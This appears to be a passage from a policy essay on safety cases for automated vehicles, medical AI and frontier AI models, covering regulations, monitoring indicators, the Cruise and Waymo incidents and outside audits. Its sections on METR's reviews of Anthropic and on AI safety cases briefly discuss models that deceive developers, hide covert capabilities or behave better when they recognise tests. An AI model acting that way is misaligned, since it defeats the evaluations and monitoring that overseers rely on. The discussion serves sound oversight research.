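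Leaving security to another rule is reasonable if someone combines the two sets of evidence. Otherwise, one team could approve the car's driving on the assumption that its software is intact, while another approves its defences without knowing which failures would injure people. techUK wants the department to publish a map showing where the framework deals with each public concern, which would at least make the division easier to follow.

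### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists their main requirements: an audited safety management system, credible test methods, proof that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitoring after release and an on-board data recorder. The rules come in two parallel texts. One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies as UN Regulation 185, is mainly for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is for countries under a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

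Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft for the second group, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" and found no quantitative performance requirements. The requirements for driving are general, and one is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this is an absolute standard, and no amount of testing could prove that a system meets it. In practice, the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, and the authority decides whether it agrees. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

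The UN regulation also compares automated driving systems with a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply this comparison. They may use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours, and the guidance doesn't favour any single approach.

The freedom to choose the reference driver can change the result. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. Under hard braking, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. A reference driver who reacts in one second travels about 14 metres before braking and stops in time. One who reacts in 1.6 seconds, which a respondent to the British government described as the time courts consider reasonable, travels about 22 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian. A manufacturer that used the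 slower driver could therefore classify the collision as unavoidable for a competent human, even though it would count as a failure against the faster driver.

An authority can correct for this by asking every manufacturer to test against the same few reference drivers, as well as the one the manufacturer prefers. Countries can also add detail. China's representative told the UN working group that its national rules would build on the global text with additional and more specific provisions. The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as the beginning of a framework and not the definitive validation of the technology.

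### US federal and Californian rules

US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so US regulators can't simply copy the UN approach. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is preparing a first notice on minimum performance standards for automated driving. The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and a test for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He hopes to finish the rules before the current presidential term ends.

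Britain and the United States both start from how a self-driving car behaves, but they assess that behaviour differently. A British official will weigh evidence about whether the car anticipates hazards well. An American standard would have to specify a hazard, a speed and a distance, and the car would pass only if it stopped in time. Until such standards exist, NHTSA mostly uses investigations and recalls to deal with problems after they appear.

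California has its own permit system, and its Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules in April 2026. As proposed a year earlier, they combine a safety case with minimum test distances of 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks at each stage of testing. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that a car has fewer than 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had about four in the insurance institute's study. Driving the minimum distance can therefore reveal a very unsafe car, but most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

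### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers too many industries to set a common pass mark. It requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must protect the system against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and examine their data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and judge the residual risk acceptable.

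The rule on thresholds is the most useful of these for a safety case because, like the 2026 templates, it requires developers to commit to a threshold before they see the results. But the provider still chooses the threshold and could satisfy the rule with a low one unless the assessor questioned it. Technical standards may eventually supply more specific thresholds for particular products.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle legislation. The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, on EUR-Lex, require documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. Both "appropriate"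 in the AI law and "unreasonable" in the vehicle rules leave the hardest decision, how good is good enough, to whoever reads the evidence.

### Numbers or argued judgement

The strongest reason to set a numerical threshold is that it makes the standard harder to change after the results are in. Developers know what to aim for, competitors face the same test, and outsiders can check whether a product passed. A standard based on a word such as "unreasonable" lacks these advantages, because two competent assessors could read the same safety case and disagree. Some respondents to the British call for evidence thought the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" was too vague to apply.

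The US standard for automatic emergency braking shows both the benefit and the drawback of requiring specified tests. New cars must pass braking tests, some at up to about 62 mph. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests, current systems did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency feared that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

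The test was useful because it showed exactly where the technology falls short, though critics could take the result as proof that fixed tests are unrealistic. If the rule had only required cars to brake as well as a careful driver would, manufacturers might have argued that their systems were good enough, and the weakness in the dark would have been much harder to see. The drawback is that a car that barely fails a fixed test gets the same result as one that never brakes. A regulator may well postpone the whole requirement rather than ban useful systems from sale.

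Numerical targets are less effective against problems that nobody anticipated. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet Stillman reports that the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A target for the average crash rate would not have caught either problem, and a specific test could have done so only if somebody had thought of it. The argument about hazards in a safety case is meant to make developers search for such situations, but Waymo had a safety case and the problems still occurred.

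The campaign group Families for Safe Streets has proposed a numerical rule meant to prevent averages from hiding poor performance in particular conditions. Its "Gain & Guard Rule", described in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), would require driverless vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operating conditions, and never worse in any one of them. The article suggests that this is achievable based on early evidence, citing Waymo's claim to be roughly eight to twelve times safer.

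Whether Waymo passes depends on which injuries and deaths the rule counts. By the company's newest figures, its cars are about 19 times safer for serious injuries and deaths and 13 times safer for injured pedestrians, but only 5.6 times safer for injuries of any kind. The second half of the rule is a good safeguard, but its effect depends on how finely a regulator divides the operating conditions. There may be enough data for a verdict if night-time rain counts as one condition, but if every combination of road, weather and hour counts separately, most combinations will have almost no data, and the regulator will have to decide whether missing evidence means failure.

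Even a strict numerical rule requires judgement, because someone has to choose the outcome, the comparator and the categories. The timing of those choices matters. A regulator that can't yet set a limit can require each developer to declare one before testing, explain why it is strict enough, and publish it with the result. After several applications, the regulator could compare the declared limits and reject any that were much weaker than the rest.

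Regulators could set fixed limits for some measurements now. For example, a track test can show whether a car stops for a child-sized dummy at night, and every manufacturer could face the same test. Death rates are harder to limit before release, because few developers will have driven enough miles to measure them. Some British respondents suggested judging the quality of the engineering first and comparing crash rates with human drivers later, as data accumulate. The government would have to publish the later benchmark before the first cars are on the road, because once a large fleet is carrying passengers, there will be strong pressure to choose a benchmark that it already meets.

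## Monitoring after release, outside review and the record of safety cases

A system that meets its declared limits at release may not meet them a year later, because patients, roads and software change. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator measures whether one claim in the safety case still holds. If the measurement crosses a set threshold, the developer has to reopen the part of the argument that relies on that claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

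A robotaxi company may track ordinary performance figures, such as waiting times or even crashes per million miles, without saying which claim a month of bad results would disprove.

### A sepsis alert that drifts

The invented sepsis alert missed 15 of 100 patients with sepsis in its trial, and its safety case claims that it will miss no more than 20. The trial also flagged 17.5% of all patients. A hospital could monitor the alert like this:

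| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The alert misses no more than 20 of every 100 patients with sepsis | Missed cases that doctors find when they review records | 60 of 300 patients |
| Patients have a blood count early enough for the model to use it | Share with a result within an hour | At least 90% |
| Nurses respond to alerts in time | Share of correct alerts with a prompt response | At least 80% |
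| Patients resemble those in the trial | Share of patients flagged each week | 14% to 21% |

Suppose the hospital moves its laboratory to another site, and the share of sepsis patients with a blood count within an hour falls from 95% to 70%. The alert misses 13% of sepsis patients who have an early blood count and 53% of those who don't. Its overall miss rate was

(0.95 × 13%) + (0.05 × 53%) = 15%,

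and it is now

(0.70 × 13%) + (0.30 × 53%) = 25%.

Nobody has touched the model, but a central claim of its safety case has become false.

The miss rate is slow to reveal this. If the wards treat 100 patients with sepsis a month, the hospital could investigate whenever the alert misses more than 20 in one month. That rule would catch the new problem in the first month 85% of the time. But an alert working normally, with a true miss rate of 15%, would also exceed the limit by chance in 6.6% of months, so the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 56%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking the alarms seriously. A limit of 60 misses in 300 patients, checked every three months, would cause a false alarm in only about 3% of years and still detect the problem 97% of the time. But by the end of those three months, the alert would have missed about 30 more patients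 than it would have with the old laboratory.

The blood-count indicator would cross its limit within days, because the hospital can measure it for every patient without waiting for a diagnosis. Near misses on the road are useful for the same reason, but the link to harm is easier to establish here because the hospital knows that the model relies on the blood count.

Once an indicator crosses its limit, the hospital should first protect patients. For instance, nurses could screen every patient who lacks an early blood count, as they did before the alert was introduced. Then the hospital can look for a remedy. Faster laboratory results would restore the original conditions. If the hospital lowered the alert threshold instead, it would have to watch whether nurses still responded to the extra alarms. A retrained model would need new evidence. The easiest response is to relax the limit, so the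 safety case should require as much justification for a new limit as for the old one.

The records can mislead the reviewers too. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and early antibiotics stop the illness, the patient may never become sick enough to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm. Retraining the model on those records would make it less likely to flag patients like those it had helped most.

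Denney, Pai and Habli suggested automating part of this work in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). In a dynamic safety case, software connects live data to the claims that depend on it, so the hospital's system could mark the miss-rate claim as doubtful on the day the blood counts slowed down. The software can only watch for problems that somebody has already connected to data, so people still have to look for new hazards and decide what to do about them.

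Companies also need someone with the authority to act on a breach. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, assesses the evidence for each claim separately and presents the status of its safety cases, including assumptions, limitations and open findings, to a safety review board every quarter. Quarterly meetings are a sensible way to review a large argument, but they would be far too slow as the only response to a truck that had stopped recognising roadworks.

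### Events that crash averages missed

In September 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres).

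A safety case might well claim that having a car pull over after a minor collision reduces risk, because it clears the lane. That claim depends on the software correctly identifying what the car has hit and where. Cruise could have monitored this using harmless collisions with things like bumpers and bollards, by checking how often the software's description matched the video. Frequent errors would have given the company a reason to keep its cars still after any collision, well before one of them struck a person. An average crash rate wouldn't provide that warning, because it counts a collision the same way whether or not the software classified it correctly.

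California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and said Cruise had not initially disclosed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A safety indicator is of little use to a regulator if the company can omit the most serious details of an incident.

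In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation after a similar event in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The district said that violations had continued after an earlier software update. None of the 19 passes injured a child, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate.

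A suitable indicator would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car fails to stop. A fleet that met 20,000 stopped buses a year and obeyed the law 99.9% of the time would still pass 20 of them illegally, while 20 failures in only 200 encounters would be a failure rate of 10%. But even a low rate wouldn't excuse repeated failures of the same kind, since a child crossing in front of the bus depends on the car stopping.

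Waymo might also have trouble counting its own failures. If the software doesn't recognise that a bus has stopped for children, it may not log that the car should have stopped. Cameras on the buses don't depend on that software, so the district could see violations that the company's records might have missed. A safety case should therefore include some indicators that use outside data, just as the hospital needs doctors to look for sepsis in patients the alert didn't flag.

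Emergency services report another kind of harm that crash statistics leave out. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for four minutes, a patient several streets away may die, and nobody would record the death as a road casualty. A Streetsblog opinion article describes a July 2026 warning from NHTSA about a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for such vehicles. Fire and ambulance services could supply an indicator by reporting each obstruction and how long it lasted.

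The article proposes that these standards also test what a vehicle does when normal driving rules stop applying, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Manufacturers would have to list such situations, demonstrate the vehicle's response and show what happens when its confidence drops. Remote helpers would have defined powers, and the company would log every use of those powers. These suggestions are practical, especially the limits on remote helpers, but testing what happens when confidence drops would miss cases where the vehicle is confident and wrong. The Cruise car didn't stop and ask for help before pulling over, because its software had interpreted the collision in a way that made pulling over look correct.

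### What outside reviewers examine

The company that runs the system usually collects the indicators and interprets them, so an outside review can be a useful check. Its value depends on whether the reviewer examines the company's procedures, the structure of its argument or the truth of its claims.

Waymo had the German testing company TÜV SÜD audit how it manages its safety case (Waymo, 2025). The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check that the company followed its policies. They confirmed that the programme complied with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard on how to structure them. This supports the claim that Waymo has a sound procedure for writing and maintaining its safety case, but it isn't evidence of how the cars behave on the road, such as whether they stop for school buses.

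The 2026 audit of Aurora's driverless trucks examined the safety argument in more depth. Aurora hired Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, and the review took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole safety case and chose a sample of claims to check. It compared them with federal guidance and industry standards, including UL 4600, and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, substantively in line with industry best practice and actively maintained.

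An auditor who checks only a sample of claims can easily miss a single fault. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and the auditor checks 50 at random. If 100 of the claims have weak evidence, the auditor will almost certainly find at least one of them. If only one claim is false, the auditor has a 5% chance of checking it, and it might be the claim about what the truck does after a collision. An auditor can improve the odds by checking every claim whose failure could kill someone and sampling only the rest. The announcement doesn't say how many claims were sampled, why they were chosen or what faults, if any, Edge Case found, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the check was.

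Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports this along with the companies' assurance that Urmson had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings. Disclosing the link was right, and the work may have been excellent. But an auditor has reasons to avoid a damning verdict when its client is paying for the review and the client's chief executive sits on its board, and the public has seen only an announcement from the firms involved. Publishing the list of findings, including those Aurora has since fixed, would do more for the audit's credibility than any assurance about who influenced it.

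Reviewers don't yet have an agreed method either. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) reports that engineers have put a lot of effort into building safety cases for driverless vehicles, but systematic ways to evaluate them are still underdeveloped. It proposes a three-stage assessment in which reviewers first trace the argument to safety cases that others have already reviewed, and then assess the quality of the evidence. Tracing the argument should save time and expose omissions, but new cases that copy an earlier case's structure could also repeat its omissions.

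### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of general-purpose AI models have been more critical in public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the catastrophic risks of its systems. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a part on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. That part is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Others are that hidden misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

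The claim about hidden misalignment illustrates the problem of overlapping evidence. Anthropic considers severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations "very unlikely", based on four lines of argument: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger verdict if they are at least partly independent, but much less well if one blind spot affects several of them. For example, both earlier and current models could recognise tests and behave better during them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

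METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

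The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. Limited capability protects people only until the models improve, so a safety case that relies on limited capability needs an indicator of covert capability, with a limit set well below the dangerous level. The margin has to be wide because, as Anthropic acknowledges, relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

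The terms of the review limited what it could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR had much more access for a second review, on AI systems automating research and development. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A safety performance indicator is meant to prevent such disagreements by making it clear whether a measurement is above or below the limit. If a threshold is open to interpretation,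 the company can interpret an unfavorable result as acceptable. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that the previous report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a related study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published version because it considered that evidence useful to competitors. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access like that of employees. Mother Jones points out that such access depends on company policy and gives reviewers far less independence than is expected of bank examiners. A company that can end the arrangement has some power over the reviewer,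 even if it never does so.

Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but a reviewer who has seen the confidential evidence can still give the public useful information. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell where they are relying on trust. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could offer a stronger guarantee.

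### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and an adviser had reviewed it. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger.

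Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over the safety case, about 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified", so a customer who counted them would have known that the work was unfinished.

Assuming that the aircraft was safe because of its 30-year record was a statistical mistake as well as a poor attitude, because changes during that time had added fuel and hot-air pipes close together. The safety case was supposed to cover risks that the record couldn't show.

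In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson drew the more general lesson that people who set out to prove a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson prefers that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause an accident. On this view, the Nimrod team was wrong to set out to prove safety, and a tidier argument might only have made the danger harder to see.

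Supporters of safety cases have taken the warning seriously. They have responded by searching for defeaters, and Waymo uses separate experts to write its safety case. Both measures should help, but a team that earns its living by getting systems approved still has an incentive to avoid raising a doubt that would stop the project. It can record and answer twenty minor doubts and never mention the serious one. Paying a second team for every serious flaw it finds would address the incentive more directly.

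Another objection is that nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents, which Habli and colleagues acknowledge although they support the method. Such evidence is hard to collect. Suppose an industry has two major accidents in the 20 years before it adopts safety cases and one in the 20 years after. Even if the true rate stayed at two per 20 years, there would be a 41% chance of one accident or none in the second period. Reforms also tend to be introduced together. After Piper Alpha, the British government introduced safety cases offshore and moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so any improvement could be due to either change.

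Individual examples don't settle the question. The oil company that noticed its missing shutdown valves while preparing a safety case might have found the problem through a thorough hazard analysis alone.

Habli and colleagues reply that the benefit comes mainly from people continually and openly questioning whether they understand the risks. They accept that without this attitude safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, and give Nimrod as an example. This is a fair account of what went wrong, but it makes the method hard to test, because no accident could count against safety cases if every failure is taken to show that the people involved lacked the right attitude.

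A better defence is that the alternative has the same weakness. Software on commercial aircraft has an excellent safety record without an explicit safety argument, but nobody can say how much each objective in the software guidelines contributes to that record. Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving teams the same system with known faults planted in it. Half the teams would write a safety case, the other half would do only a hazard analysis, and the researchers would count the faults each group found. This would test Leveson's prediction directly, though it wouldn't measure accidents.

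### How AI developers have adopted the method

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most capable general-purpose models, mainly for starting too late. Most try to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour, whereas a safety case in nuclear power or defence begins with the first design and continues until the system is retired. The paper gives the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because none crashed during tests. Decisions about a model's training data also affect the argument for its safety. A developer who removes material about dangerous pathogens before training has a different argument from one who trains on it and then teaches the model to refuse.

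The comparison with aircraft is limited because developers can't predict a language model's behavior from its training data the way engineers can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests. Its conclusions will probably be weaker as a result, but it should still include the earlier decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also find basic faults in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are sufficient. Another proposal would turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that led regulators to adopt safety cases. Some cases count only disasters with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a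 model becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes those thresholds. A good hazard log would record the flaw earlier, while its consequences were still small.

They warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. Both sides object to a persuasive document written at the end.

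Their remedy is less convincing for the most extreme risks. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, multiplying that chance by the severity could make the risk appear infinite. They suggest the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so the rule gives no point at which to stop adding safeguards. Regulators would first have to set a maximum tolerable probability, as they do for deaths at nuclear plants, and there is no agreed figure for AI.

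Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument about two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, their diagram has separate claims about development, release and the period after release. The example uses results from existing research to show where evidence would go, but it isn't a safety case for an actual model. A developer who wanted to test the approach could apply it to the next model before training starts, record which decisions it changed, and let an outside reviewer compare that record with the finished safety case.
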